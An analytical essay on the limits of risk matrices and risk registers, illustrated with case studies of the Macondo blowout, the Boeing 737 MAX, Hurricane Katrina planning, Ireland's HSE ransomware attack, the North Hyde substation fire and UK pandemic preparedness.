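A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other, with each cell labelled "low", "medium" or "high", for example. In "What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?" (2008), the risk analyst Tony Cox examined the mathematics of these grids and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. It may give the same rating to very different risks, or a higher rating to the smaller of two risks. Money allocated by these ratings then goes to the wrong hazards. Cox also objected that the categories are ambiguous, so two people can put the same hazard in different cells.

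His most striking result concerns hazards whose likelihood falls as their severity rises. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, describe the example he used, a matrix with only four cells. "Low" on both sides gives a low risk, "high" on both gives a high risk, and the two mixed cells are medium. The true risk is frequency times severity, and the hazards all lie on a line where

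frequency = z − severity

Suppose frequency and severity both run from 0 to 1, the boundary between low and high is 0.5, and z is 0.75, so that frequency equals 0.75 minus severity. A hazard with severity 0.1 then has frequency 0.65. The matrix rates it medium, but its true risk is only 0.065. A hazard with severity 0.375 also has frequency 0.375. The matrix rates it low, but its true risk is about 0.141, more than twice as large. Every medium hazard on this line has a true risk of at most 0.125, and every low one has a true risk of at least 0.125. Someone who used the matrix to choose the worse of a medium and a low hazard on this line would therefore almost always be wrong, while choosing at random would be right half the time.

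The management blog Eight to Late (2009) explains that risk matrices can misrank hazards even when likelihood and severity are independent and evenly spread; a negative correlation between the two makes this worse. That correlation is to be expected in a real register because, as Vatanpour and colleagues point out, organisations have already worked to make the most serious hazards rare, so the remaining hazards tend to be either frequent and mild or rare and severe.

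They also tested the idea on real data on twelve infections that blood transfusions can transmit. For most of them they took the frequency among Canadian blood donors between 1987 and 1996, and they assigned severities by judgement. Frequency and severity had a correlation of −0.81, so Cox's condition held. Yet the infections that the matrix rated medium carried more risk than those it rated low. The researchers found a ranking error only after they generated extra data points from a curve fitted to the real ones. They concluded that matrices should inform decisions but not drive them.

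This gives users of matrices limited reassurance. The real infections rated "low" differed in risk by a factor of 1,000, so a hospital with money to deal with only one of them could not use the matrix to choose which. The data also contained no infections in the highest risk categories, where a mistake would matter most.

Defenders of matrices mostly accept the mathematical criticisms. The risk consultant Julian Talbot (2018) accepts that matrices have many limitations and can mislead in inexperienced or biased hands, but finds them very effective for getting timely results from a workshop and for presenting complicated data. When the decision analyst Reidar Bratvold criticized matrices before an oil-industry audience, some practitioners replied that matrices were good for communication despite their flaws, according to Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix*. Bratvold answered that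 they only give the illusion of communication, and that risk management is too important for simplicity to be the goal.

In another reply, Talbot complains that the only table of consequences in Cox's paper is poor and that the paper lacks proper descriptions of the likelihood levels. Good descriptions would reduce ambiguity by making two people more likely to choose the same cell, but they wouldn't fix the four-cell example, where everyone already agrees on every hazard's exact frequency and severity. Cox acknowledged, in a passage quoted by the software company Wolters Kluwer, that matrices can be very useful when likelihood and severity rise together.

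A risk matrix does little harm in a workshop if people go on to discuss the ratings. It becomes harmful when an organisation attaches a rule to the ratings, such as "no action needed below high", because people then stop discussing a hazard once it is rated.

### The Macondo well

On the evening of 20 April 2010, the crew of the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon was finishing an exploratory well called Macondo in the Gulf of Mexico. BP operated the well, and Transocean owned the rig. Oil and gas had been entering the well, which drillers call a kick, and the crew had not noticed. The kick grew into a blowout, an uncontrolled flow up to the rig, where the gas exploded. Eleven men died and almost five million barrels of oil escaped over the next 87 days, according to the *Report Regarding the Causes of the April 20, 2010 Macondo Well Blowout* (2011) by BOEMRE, the US agency that then regulated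 offshore drilling.

In January 2009 BP issued a standard requiring each facility to keep a risk register with a plan for managing the risks in it. The Macondo engineers' register was a spreadsheet listing 23 risks. For each risk they could choose among eight categories: health and safety, environmental, reputation, cost, schedule, production, reserves and net present value. They filed all 23 under cost, production or schedule. They filed a well-control problem, meaning a failure to keep oil and gas from flowing into the well, under cost.

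Investigators disagree slightly about whether the risk register had a safety category. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill's *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) describes a register without one, while BOEMRE found that the category was there and the engineers chose not to use it. BOEMRE's version is more damaging to the engineers, because it means they left safety out even though the form included it.

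The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) explains how the engineers reached the score. They rated the impact of an uncontrolled well-control event as "medium", which meant a cost of $1 million to $3 million, or two to six days' rent for the rig at the roughly $533,000 a day BP was paying. They had in mind the loss of the hole they had drilled, not a blowout. The hole would presumably be lost because the pipe got stuck or the drilling fluid leaked away into the rock. Both happened at Macondo before the blowout, so the estimate was reasonable for the scenario they chose.

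For a medium risk, BP's rule called for further reduction only "where cost beneficial", so BP accepted the risk and proposed no additional action. The engineers had arrived at the medium rating by making two of the mistakes described above, capping the worst case and using the wrong category.

Nobody corrected the score later. BOEMRE found that the team did no risk analysis in the register after 20 June 2009, ten months before the blowout. The Chemical Safety Board places the register's completion in the same month as a draft plan dated January 2010 in its notes, which is hard to reconcile with BOEMRE's date. On either chronology, the team finished the register before the decisions that mattered most.

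BOEMRE lists seven of those decisions. For example, the team used six centralizers when it could have used 21. Centralizers hold the steel pipe in the middle of the hole so that cement can surround it evenly. The team also skipped a test of the cement. All seven decisions saved money and rig time, and BOEMRE judged that five of them increased the risk. It found no evidence that the team had formally assessed them. In an email about the centralizers, one engineer wrote "we'll probably be fine and we'll get a good cement job," which is an informal estimate of likelihood that nobody could check.

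Transocean's separate assessment of the rig, made in 2004, correctly called the consequences of a blowout "extremely severe". But its scale gave an event a "low" likelihood if it was known to have happened somewhere in the industry, and "medium" only if it had happened on the Deepwater Horizon itself. A rig may not survive its first blowout, so the higher rating would rarely have come in time to be useful. Using this scale, Transocean rated the overall risk as medium and made no recommendations. It had not revised the assessment by 2010, although its own manual required reviews and updates.

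BP's own company-level assessment is the best evidence that its score was too low. In January 2010 the company identified blowouts as one of the two greatest major-accident risks in its Gulf of Mexico drilling, with the potential to kill three or more people. It put the Deepwater Horizon, which it hired, in the "high risk" group. But it carried out no detailed study of its hired rigs, and the resulting action plans covered only rigs it owned. In early 2010 it owned one drilling rig in the Gulf. The Macondo team was working from a separate rating of the same hazard, which measured severity as the cost of a few days' rig rental instead of in deaths.

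A strict reader could class the blowout as Absent, because the register entry described a lost hole and listed no mitigation that would have stopped a blowout. The case is borderline, but Underscored seems to me the better label because the register named well control and scored only its mildest outcome.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tend to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counteract this. When a sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. A reading from one sensor was enough to activate it. If the pilots moved the stabilizer back and the reading stayed high, MCAS activated again after five seconds.

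On 29 October 2018 a faulty reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 a faulty reading also set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and the crash killed 157 people.

NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes a functional hazard assessment, in which engineers consider what would happen if each function of an aircraft failed and assign each failure a severity class. Boeing's engineers listed the hazard of MCAS activating when it should not and moving the stabilizer as far as it could, and classed it as "major" in normal flight.

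Aviation engineers use the severity class to decide how unlikely a failure has to be. The usual limits are:

| Class | Effect of the failure | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, or a crew too burdened to be relied on | 1 in 10 million |
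| Catastrophic | The aircraft cannot continue to fly and land safely | 1 in 1 billion |

An older scheme has only three classes, and some summaries of it give 1 in 10 million for "major". Under the usual limits, a fleet that flies a million hours a year could have ten major failures a year and still comply, but only one catastrophic failure in a thousand years. In the hospital's register, a wrong severity doesn't affect the likelihood, but here rating a failure's severity too low also raises the likelihood allowed, by a factor of 10,000 if engineers class a catastrophic failure as major.

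The class also determined how thoroughly Boeing had to look for causes. AirInsight quotes the Indonesian accident report's finding that "major" did not require a failure modes and effects analysis, which works upwards from each part that could break, or a fault tree analysis, which works downwards from the accident to its possible causes. Either analysis would have been a natural place to notice that one bad sensor could activate MCAS.

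The "major" rating depended on an assumption by Boeing's engineers that a crew would readily recognise the unwanted movement, counter it with the ordinary controls, and act immediately (within three seconds, according to AirlineRatings) to relieve the force on the control column. If the movement continued, they assumed the crew would follow a memorised procedure and switch off the stabilizer's electric motor. Boeing made these assumptions for all its models, and guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, allowed them.

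Boeing tested the pilots' response in a simulator, but simulated only the stabilizer's movement and not the faulty sensor that might cause it. The pilots therefore saw a wheel turning, felt the column get heavier and watched the nose drop. On the accident flights, the bad sensor also set off a device that shakes the control column to warn of a stall, along with warnings that the speed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit differed. The crews had to work out which of several apparent emergencies they were in. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the pilots countered it each time until the last few.

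After the original safety assessment, Boeing also increased the distance that the MCAS software could move the stabilizer from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, far more than the assessment had specified, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019). Accounts of Boeing's response differ. According to the NTSB, pilots re-evaluated the hazard in a simulator after a revision in March 2016 and left its class unchanged. AirlineRatings, reporting the Indonesian findings, states that Boeing did not test the full 2.5 degrees at low speed, or repeated activations. Neither account has Boeing testing the pilots with the warnings that a bad sensor would cause.

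Boeing could argue that it followed the FAA's guidance and that its assumption about pilots' response was plausible. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. After several activations, the captain switched off the motor, switched it back on, saw the problem return, and switched it off for the rest of the flight, which landed safely. But this crew did not respond immediately either, and a "major" rating is justified only if nearly every crew can cope, including crews that respond less well than this one.

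There was good evidence against the assumption before the FAA certified the aircraft in 2017. An FAA team had warned in 1996 that secondary alarms could make it hard for pilots to identify the primary failure. In 2002 a study by the FAA and the industry found that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design, and that qualitative methods were not "very satisfactory". In 2009 an Air France crew failed to diagnose a blocked speed sensor amid a succession of failure messages, and their aircraft crashed into the Atlantic.

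I would therefore call the hazard Underscored, even though the safeguard that failed was a human response. Boeing had assumed that response when it assigned the severity class, before anyone decided which other safeguards the aircraft needed. A class of "hazardous" or "catastrophic" would have required a more thorough analysis and a much lower probability of failure, which would have been difficult to achieve with a single sensor.

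### Showing beforehand that a score is wrong

Both arguments above would hold even if the Macondo and 737 MAX disasters had not happened. BP would still have had two incompatible ratings for a blowout, and Boeing's simulator tests would still have left out the alarms.

The easiest check is to sort a register by type of harm. If a drilling project's register lists 23 risks and none of them is to health and safety, even someone who knows nothing about drilling should be suspicious. The next easiest is to find out whether anyone else has rated the same hazard, and to ask for an explanation if the ratings differ. BP's team might have answered, for example, that another document dealt with blowouts, and the questioner could then have looked for that document.

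If a score rests on an assumption, the assumption should be tested by experiment. Boeing could have fed a false sensor reading into the simulator, along with every alarm it would trigger, and timed the responses of a range of airline pilots. It helps to work out before such a test how wrong the assumption must be to change the score. If a response within three seconds makes a failure major and one after ten seconds makes it catastrophic, the proportion of pilots who take longer than ten seconds matters more than the average time. If one crew in a hundred is that slow, a failure that occurs once in 100,000 hours will destroy an aircraft once in 10 million hours, which is a hundred times the rate allowed for a catastrophic failure.

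An assessment of an airliner contains too many assumptions for any company to test them all this way. The work would be manageable if the company started with the assumptions that determine whether a hazard is placed in a class that involves deaths or in the one below it. A design change, such as quadrupling the movement of a control surface, is another good reason to test.

These checks can also raise false alarms. Investigators usually open a register after a disaster, so nobody knows how many drilling teams have filed well control under "cost" and finished their wells safely. A poorly supported score therefore shows that the organisation doesn't know how likely a disaster is, not that one is likely. That is still a good reason not to base spending decisions on the score alone.

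Likelihoods are harder to challenge than severities. The flaws in Transocean's scale were easy to see, but a better estimate of the likelihood of a blowout would have required a count of past blowouts and of wells drilled, and a judgement about how closely Macondo resembled those wells. Two competent engineers could easily differ by a factor of ten, which on many scales is a whole band. When they do, it is better to record both estimates and ask the board whether it would make the same decision under each. The hospital, for example, would move its generators if the estimate were 1 in 50 but not if it were 1 in 500.

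## Hazards rated correctly but not mitigated or funded

Suppose the hospital's board agrees that the flood scores 15, which is above its threshold for action, and a flood still ruins the generators in the basement. The board had the right information, so something must have gone wrong after the scoring. There are four main possibilities:

- No owner. The entry names nobody, or it names three departments, each of which assumes that another is dealing with it.
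- An owner without money or authority. The director of estates asks for the money every year, and a finance committee that has never seen the flood's score refuses. The budget cuts before the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery are partly a case of this.
- An action opened and never finished. The builders have moved one of the two generators, and the register has shown the job as "in progress" since 2019.
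- A mitigation recorded as working that was not. Both generators are upstairs, but nobody has started them since the move. Safeguards can also end up switched off after they have passed their tests, as has happened at an AI developer.

These overlap, since an action without an owner is unlikely to be finished. Each of the three disasters below involved at least two of them.

### When leaving a risk alone is reasonable

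No organisation can fund every mitigation on its register. A board that turns one down may have spent the money on something better. If the disaster then happens, investigators see the refusal but not any accidents the money prevented elsewhere. Treating every refusal as negligence would be unfair, and it would encourage boards to fund the mitigations they would be most embarrassed to have refused.

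Whether a mitigation is worth its price is partly arithmetic. Suppose an organisation has a 1-in-100 chance each year of losing 500 million, and a mitigation costing 10 million would halve that chance. The mitigation would cut the expected loss from 5 million a year to 2.5 million, so it would pay for itself in four years. It is worth buying for a building that will stand for another thirty years, but for one due to close in three it would save only 7.5 million, and the board would be right to refuse it. The board would also be right to refuse if it had only 10 million to spend and a different mitigation would save 4 million a year.

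If the chance of the loss were 1 in 1,000, the mitigation would save 250,000 a year and take forty years to pay for itself. Estimates for rare events can be that uncertain, so engineers may disagree about whether refusing the mitigation is reckless or sensible.

Each year of delay also costs 2.5 million in expected losses, minus what the unspent 10 million earns, which is 500,000 at 5% interest. The net cost of 2 million might be acceptable for one year if the engineers have more urgent work, but over five years it adds up to 10 million, as much as the mitigation costs.

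This calculation ignores who bears the loss. If 450 million of the 500 million would fall on other people, the organisation itself saves only 250,000 a year, and it may reasonably judge the mitigation a bad investment even though the public would gain from it. The calculation also treats losing 500 million as exactly 500 times as bad as losing 1 million, which is wrong if the larger loss would bankrupt the organisation.

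A missing mitigation is therefore weak evidence of neglect. An auditor learns more by checking whether anyone decided to do without it. A risk counts as accepted if someone with authority recorded a dated decision stating the residual risk and the reason for leaving it in place. Otherwise it counts as neglected. For example, the hospital's board might record on 3 March that the flood risk will stay at 15 because the hospital is moving to higher ground in two years.

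The test requires a date to show that the decision came before the flood and how old it is. It requires someone with authority because that person could have chosen to pay for the mitigation. The stated residual risk shows what that person believed they were accepting, and the reason lets others notice when it no longer applies. For example, if the hospital's move falls through, the board has to decide again.

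The test doesn't assess whether the decision was wise, so a board could accept a terrible risk for a poor reason and still pass. People who weighed a risk carefully but wrote nothing down would fail. That is harsh, but after a disaster an outsider can't easily tell them from people who forgot the risk.

### Hurricane Pam and Hurricane Katrina

In September 1998 Hurricane Georges was heading for Louisiana but veered away from New Orleans at the last moment. The state's emergency planners then met to work out what a direct hit would have done, and in August 2000 they asked the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to pay for a response plan. FEMA did not reply at the time. *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of the US Senate's 2006 report on Katrina, describes nearly five years of delays before the planners received the funding.

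FEMA hired a contractor in September 2001, but the project moved in "starts and stops" for a year, partly because of budget problems and because FEMA had reassigned staff to homeland security. When more money arrived in March 2004, the planners had to spend it by the end of September. That left too little time to write a plan and then test it with an exercise, as planners usually do, so they held the exercise first and wrote a draft plan from the results.

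In July 2004, about 300 officials took part in an exercise simulating a slow hurricane called Pam. In the scenario, the storm flooded most of New Orleans and killed about 60,000 people (some documents say 67,000). After it struck, between 200,000 and 300,000 people needed evacuating, and hospital generators ran out of fuel or failed before anyone could move the patients.

Katrina struck on 29 August 2005. Much of the scenario came true, although the death toll was far lower, at more than 1,500 according to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Hurricane Katrina* (2006). In the transcript of a hearing, the committee's *Preparing for a Catastrophe* (2006), Senator Joseph Lieberman said that Katrina had passed about 15 miles east of the city, while Pam hit it directly. Senator Susan Collins said the exercise had assumed that water would flow over the levees but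 not breach them. Even without a breach, the scenario hardly understated the severity. FEMA had reportedly ranked the hazard among the country's three worst by 2001, so it was neither Absent nor Underscored.

In April 2004 FEMA judged the proposed exercise too expensive, and the state dropped six of its fourteen topics, including evacuation before the storm. FEMA then postponed a further workshop planned for September 2004 because it couldn't find $15,000 for participants' travel, about 1% of the $1.5 million it had committed to the project by August 2005. The Senate chapter points out that Louisiana could have considered paying the $15,000 itself. The workshop on transport did not take place until late July 2005.

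Participants in that workshop reported that they had finished planning supply distribution but were "less than 10% done" with transport planning. New Orleans had reserved buses but did not have enough qualified drivers. The contractor delivered a draft transport plan to FEMA two days before Katrina made landfall.

For most of this time, the state planners and FEMA's regional office had responsibility but no money. Eric Tolbert, FEMA's former director of response, told Senate staff that he was "under no pressure to continue with it because I didn't have money anyway". No single agency was responsible for providing the buses. The participants agreed that 600 buses and 1,200 drivers should be in place 50 hours before landfall. They listed "Local/State/Federal" beside the buses, and the same three levels of government plus volunteers beside the drivers. No level of government arranged the buses.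 During Katrina, rescuers took people to dry ground, as the draft plan proposed, and many then waited there for days without food, water or transport.

It is hard to know how much the $15,000 would have changed. The parts of the plan that existed helped. Medical staff used its idea of central triage sites, and the Louisiana National Guard applied its lessons about distributing food and water. With ten more months the planners might have finished the transport section, but somebody would still have had to recruit the drivers. The House of Representatives report *A Failure of Initiative* criticised a "perplexing inability to learn" from Pam and other exercises, so even a better plan might have gone unused. The levees were a separate failure, closer to a mitigation that was recorded as working but did not work.

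The September 2004 postponement fails the acceptance test. Its date and reason are known, but the Senate's account mentions nobody in authority who stated what risk New Orleans would run in the meantime. The decision to drop pre-storm evacuation was closer to acceptance, because officials said that other studies and the state's own plans already covered it. But the Senate chapter's only sources for that reason are later interviews and testimony. Any statement of the residual risk would also have had to mention the people around New Orleans without transport. A 2002 summary published by FEMA's regional office had put their number at about 100,000.

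### The attack on Ireland's health service

Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE) runs the country's public health services, including 54 acute hospitals. In March 2021 one of its computer users opened a malicious spreadsheet attached to an email. The attacker spent the next eight weeks moving through the network and stealing data. Early on 14 May the attacker released ransomware, which encrypts files so that the attacker can demand payment for the key. The HSE switched off all its computer systems to contain the damage, and many staff went back to pen and paper. According to the technology news site The Stack, the attack affected more than 80% of the HSE's systems, and 31 of the acute hospitals cancelled services, including surgery and radiotherapy.

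*Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), a review that the HSE's board commissioned from the consultancy PwC, reports that the corporate risk register had rated cybersecurity a "High" risk since early 2019. At the time of the attack, the risk scored 16, with a likelihood of 4 ("likely, with a 75% probability") and an impact of "Major", which must also have counted as 4.

This case is better described as Unmitigated than as Underscored because the score was good enough to act on. An attack that disables a whole national health service might deserve a 5 for severity, which would have raised the score to 20, but the hazard was already in the "High" category and its 75% likelihood should have been alarming enough. If that likelihood is for a single year and replaces the 1-in-100 chance in the invented example, halving it saves 187.5 million a year instead of 2.5 million.

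PwC found that no single senior executive or manager at the HSE was responsible for cybersecurity. The interim chief information officer, in post since late 2018, had little authority or money to change anything across the many organisations that shared the network. The HSE had more than 70,000 devices and about 15 full-time-equivalent security staff, two of whom were students.

The HSE had a plan to mitigate its cyber risk, which managers revised after a board committee reviewed the risk with them in September 2020. Several of the plan's actions were not due until after the attack, and the completed ones had made no material difference to the risk.

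The HSE lacked or neglected many basic safeguards. Its network was largely undivided, so an attacker who got into one organisation could reach others. It did not install security updates reliably, and it had no monitoring team capable of investigating alerts across the network. It relied on a single antivirus product, which had not been updated on the first infected computer for over a year. Because the HSE was relying on that product, this is close to a case of a mitigation being recorded as working when it was not.

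Several alerts preceded the ransomware. One hospital noticed malicious activity on 10 May, another passed alerts to the HSE on 12 May, and the antivirus supplier emailed on 13 May about threats its software had not dealt with. The HSE did not open a cybersecurity investigation in response to any of them. The hospital that had passed on its alerts and the Department of Health stopped attacks on their own networks on 13 May. This suggests that ordinary methods could have prevented much of the harm, especially as the attacker used well-known techniques.

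On 20 May the attacker released the decryption key without a ransom, but the HSE still needed four months to recover. PwC thought that without the key, recovery would probably have taken much longer and the HSE would have lost a significant amount of data, because it copied its backups to offline tape only periodically.

In the HSE's defence, fixing these problems was going to be expensive. PwC expected it to cost a multiple of what the HSE was spending on technology and resilience. The HSE's 2021 budget was nearly €22 billion, of which about €200 million was for IT. A board could have decided to fund nurses and operating theatres first, and many patients might have agreed with that choice.

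The board made no such decision. The committee reviewed the risk in September 2020, and its members had some authority, but the review led to a plan for reducing the risk. The HSE would remain exposed until the plan's later actions were complete, and somebody needed to say how exposed. According to PwC, nobody had fully explained the gravity of the risk to the board or compared it with a defined risk appetite, the amount of risk an organisation is willing to take. The case therefore fails the acceptance test because nobody stated the residual risk, although the committee came closer to passing than an organisation that never discussed the subject.

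### The North Hyde fire and Heathrow

North Hyde is an electricity substation in west London that supplies part of Heathrow, the largest airport in Europe. Late on 20 March 2025, one of its three large transformers caught fire. Damage from the fire disconnected a second transformer 28 minutes later. The third was undamaged but also lost its supply because it shared a circuit with the second. More than 71,000 customers lost power, and Heathrow closed early the next morning.

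The fire began in a bushing, an insulated connector that carries high-voltage current into a transformer's oil-filled tank. Water had probably got in and caused a short circuit. The *North Hyde Review Final Report* (2025), by Britain's National Energy System Operator, reports that engineers from National Grid, which owns the transformer, had taken an oil sample from that bushing in July 2018. The sample's moisture level was in the worst category. Under National Grid's guidance, such a reading was a sign of "an imminent fault", and engineers were supposed to replace the bushing and keep the transformer out of service until they had done so or taken other steps to reduce the risk.

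The engineers recorded the reading in an online system, but nobody took the required action during the next six years and eight months. NESO blames ineffective controls, which failed to detect the missed action, and does not report that anyone decided against replacing the bushing. In December 2020 National Grid issued a procedure with clearer roles and responsibilities for oil sampling. This suggests that the earlier roles had been unclear, and that nobody was clearly responsible for acting on the reading. The new procedure did not require anyone to review old readings.

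Routine maintenance might have given engineers another chance to sample the oil, because they can do this only when a transformer is switched off. National Grid tried repeatedly to schedule the work:

| Planned date | Why the maintenance did not happen |
|---|---|
| October 2021 | National Grid gave priority to work it considered higher-risk |
| October 2022 | A problem with a neighbouring transformer at North Hyde |
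| September 2024 | A defect at another substation meant that North Hyde had to stay in service |
| May 2025 | National Grid moved the work to November 2025 to make better use of its staff, and the fire came first |

These reasons are all plausible. From December 2022 National Grid also required checks every three months for radio interference and unusual heat. The checks could not detect moisture, though they might have detected problems it caused. The last checks before the fire, in December 2024, found nothing of concern, and the next were due three days after it.

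National Grid's yearly score for the transformer's condition was 12.7, on a scale where 0 is new and 100 is the end of its life. The score left out bushings because engineers can replace them. Leaving them out makes sense when deciding when to buy a new transformer, but the score would have badly misled anyone who used it to judge the risk of a fire.

The substation's fire suppression system was also out of order, as a 2022 review and a July 2024 fire risk assessment had both found. The 2024 assessors warned that a transformer fire "would not be suitably suppressed", and National Grid opened a high-priority action to service the pump, but the action was still open when the fire started. NESO could not establish whether a working system would have helped. National Grid thought it would probably have been ineffective against an explosive failure, and the London Fire Brigade thought the initial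 failure had probably damaged the system anyway. The pump is therefore a clear example of an unfinished action, but perhaps not an important cause of the blackout.

National Grid's corporate register listed loss of supply, and its asset risks included fires at operational sites. But the company had no risk assessment for North Hyde as a whole, and no process for considering that a transformer with overdue maintenance was in a substation without working fire suppression.

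The maintenance deferrals come fairly close to passing the acceptance test, since they had dates and reasons and, from late 2022, a set of compensating checks. However, National Grid was accepting only the risk of a transformer that was late for basic maintenance, and nobody had accepted the risk of one with a bushing that, according to the company's own guidance, was about to fail. The moisture reading fails every part of the test because nobody made a decision about it. The pump also fails, since opening a repair job is different from deciding to run the transformers without protection until the repair is finished.

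Heathrow had its own register entry for losing one of its three electricity supply points. Its managers knew this could close the airport while engineers switched equipment over to the other two, and they classed it as a high-impact, low-probability event. They kept trained engineers on site and had a plan for the switching, which took about as long as the 10 to 12 hours they had expected. The register also listed a new ring of cable that could have sped up recovery, but Heathrow had neither fully explored nor built it. NESO concluded that the airport had known about the risk and accepted it.

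Heathrow's rating of low probability was reasonable. The previous fire in a transformer of this kind in service on National Grid's network was in 2013. The network has about 800 transformers, so one fire in twelve years is roughly 1 in 10,000 per transformer per year. A supply point can fail for other reasons, but these figures don't suggest that Heathrow rated the hazard too low. Neither company's register could have shown the whole risk. Given its moisture reading, this transformer was much more likely to catch fire, but the reading was in National Grid's records. National Grid said it had not known what losing a supply point could do to Heathrow.

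Heathrow's acceptance of the risk still falls short of the test. The airport accepted it because it expected an "uninterruptable" supply except in limited circumstances, but the standards for the electricity network do not guarantee that for any single supply point. A review commissioned by Heathrow found that people outside the technical team knew less about how long an outage might last and which systems it would affect. If the executives who could have paid for the cable ring were among them, they accepted the risk without knowing its size. NESO also gives no date for the decision.

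Ofgem (2025), the energy regulator, called the cause of the fire preventable and announced an enforcement investigation. According to Ofgem's *Investigation into National Grid Electricity Transmission plc and its compliance with obligations*, one question is whether National Grid met its duty to have the resources to run its network properly. The case was still open in March 2026. Ofgem (2026) announced that National Grid had agreed that month to pay £20 million over licence failures at Harker, a substation in Cumbria, after an investigation under the same licence condition.

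Ofgem also wanted to know whether North Hyde was an isolated case, so National Grid hired the engineering consultancy DNV to audit 20 substations. *DNV Independent Asset Audit* (Cliteur, Holmes and colleagues, 2025) partly supports the company. The auditors considered some deferral of work "generally reasonable and sometimes unavoidable". National Grid had deferred 10.8% of required jobs, within its own limit of 15%. The auditors found no case of engineers missing necessary work through human error on the equipment with the worst health indicators.

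They also found that engineers had taken only 67 of 92 bushing oil samples (72.8%) on time. Some lateness is understandable because the transformer has to be switched off first, but this was the type of test that had given warning at North Hyde. A 15% limit on deferrals also doesn't restrict which jobs are deferred, so a company could comply while postponing the most important job on its network.

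The audit's more basic finding was that the repairs engineers ordered after an inspection had a priority but no due date, so Cliteur and colleagues could not calculate how many were late. Other network companies had the same problem. Without a due date, a repair can stay unfinished without anyone having to decide whether to accept the risk for longer.

In the letter *Independent Asset Audit on critical National Grid Electricity Transmission (NGET) substation assets*, Bingham (2026) asked the company for target dates for these repairs, a better way to escalate deferred maintenance, and an investigation into why engineers were postponing bushing samples. Two days later, National Grid (2026) promised a plan with accountable owners and milestones, and set a deadline of 30 April 2026 for the changes to deferred maintenance.

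## Disasters that fit more than one type

Someone could call the North Hyde substation fire Absent instead of Unmitigated, because National Grid had not assessed the substation as a whole. The same argument can arise over many disasters, especially when an organisation keeps several registers or describes one hazard at several levels of detail. A reasonable person could place Covid-19 in Britain, or the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, under any of the three types.

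### Covid-19 in Britain

British risk assessments consistently ranked pandemic influenza first among civil emergencies from 2005 until Covid-19 arrived (Hallett, 2024, *Module 1 report*). The report, from the public inquiry into the country's handling of the pandemic, quotes a briefing that officials gave Matt Hancock when he became health secretary in July 2018. The briefing put the chance of a flu pandemic at 3% a year, which comes to about 14% over five years (1 − 0.97⁵), and the deaths in a "reasonable worst case" at 750,000.

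A reasonable worst case is a bad but plausible scenario that officials choose to stand for a whole group of risks. For infectious diseases in people they had two, a flu pandemic and an outbreak of some other new disease:

| Edition | Deaths, flu pandemic | Deaths, other new disease | Non-fatal cases, other new disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 | 2,000 to 10,000 |
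| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 | 2,000 |

In the 2019 edition, the flu pandemic scenario had 4,100 times as many deaths as the other disease scenario. No scenario covered a non-flu disease that spread as widely as flu. The health department had based the other scenario on SARS, a coronavirus whose outbreaks ended in 2004 without becoming a pandemic.

Covid-19 was Unmitigated if the hazard is defined as "a pandemic", which was at the top of the risk register. A 2016 exercise called Cygnus showed that a severe flu pandemic could overwhelm hospitals and social care. In February 2017 a ministerial committee chaired by the prime minister agreed to improve preparations, and a month later officials set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board. One of its chairs was Katharine Hammond, who ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office unit that produced the risk assessments. By August she was warning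 of a "lack of resource". The ministerial committee never met again, and the board did not meet for a year from November 2018.

By then officials were busy preparing for Britain to leave the European Union without a deal. In a witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), Hammond says that her secretariat wrote to the responsible minister in January 2019 to explain which pandemic work would stop. Most of it stopped, but work continued on a draft law and on plans for handling a large number of deaths, and the government used both in 2020. Hammond thinks the pause was rational, and that the no-deal work may have helped on balance, partly because it trained about 15,000 civil servants in crisis management. The pause comes close to passing the acceptance test, since it had a date, a reason and a responsible minister. However, Hammond does not mention anyone stating how much risk the country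 would run in the meantime.

If the hazard is defined as "a new infectious disease other than flu", it was Underscored. In 2013 the government's expert committee on dangerous pathogens called such an outbreak "likely" but declined to estimate its impact. Officials still entered a figure of 200 deaths. In the 2019 edition, that figure assumed that basic contact tracing would control the outbreak, so officials had scored the hazard as if a mitigation would work. They had also overstated the mitigation. Editions from 2008 to 2019 repeatedly referred to a national contingency plan for SARS, but when Hallett asked for it, she received only interim plans from two health agencies. She was not satisfied that a national plan had ever existed.

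Finally, if the hazard is described as "a pandemic of a disease other than flu", it was Absent. Hallett uses nearly this description when she calls the lack of such a scenario a "fundamental error".

### The Inquiry's five flaws and the officials' replies

Hallett finds five major flaws in how officials assessed risk:

- They relied too much on one scenario, pandemic flu, and on how likely it was.
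- They planned to cope with the effects of a disease instead of stopping its spread.
- They neglected the way one emergency can set off others, including through the government's own response.
- They neglected long-term risks, such as poor public health, and the people whom these make vulnerable.
- They did not connect the assessment to a strategy, so nobody concentrated on building the capacity to test, trace and isolate large numbers of people.

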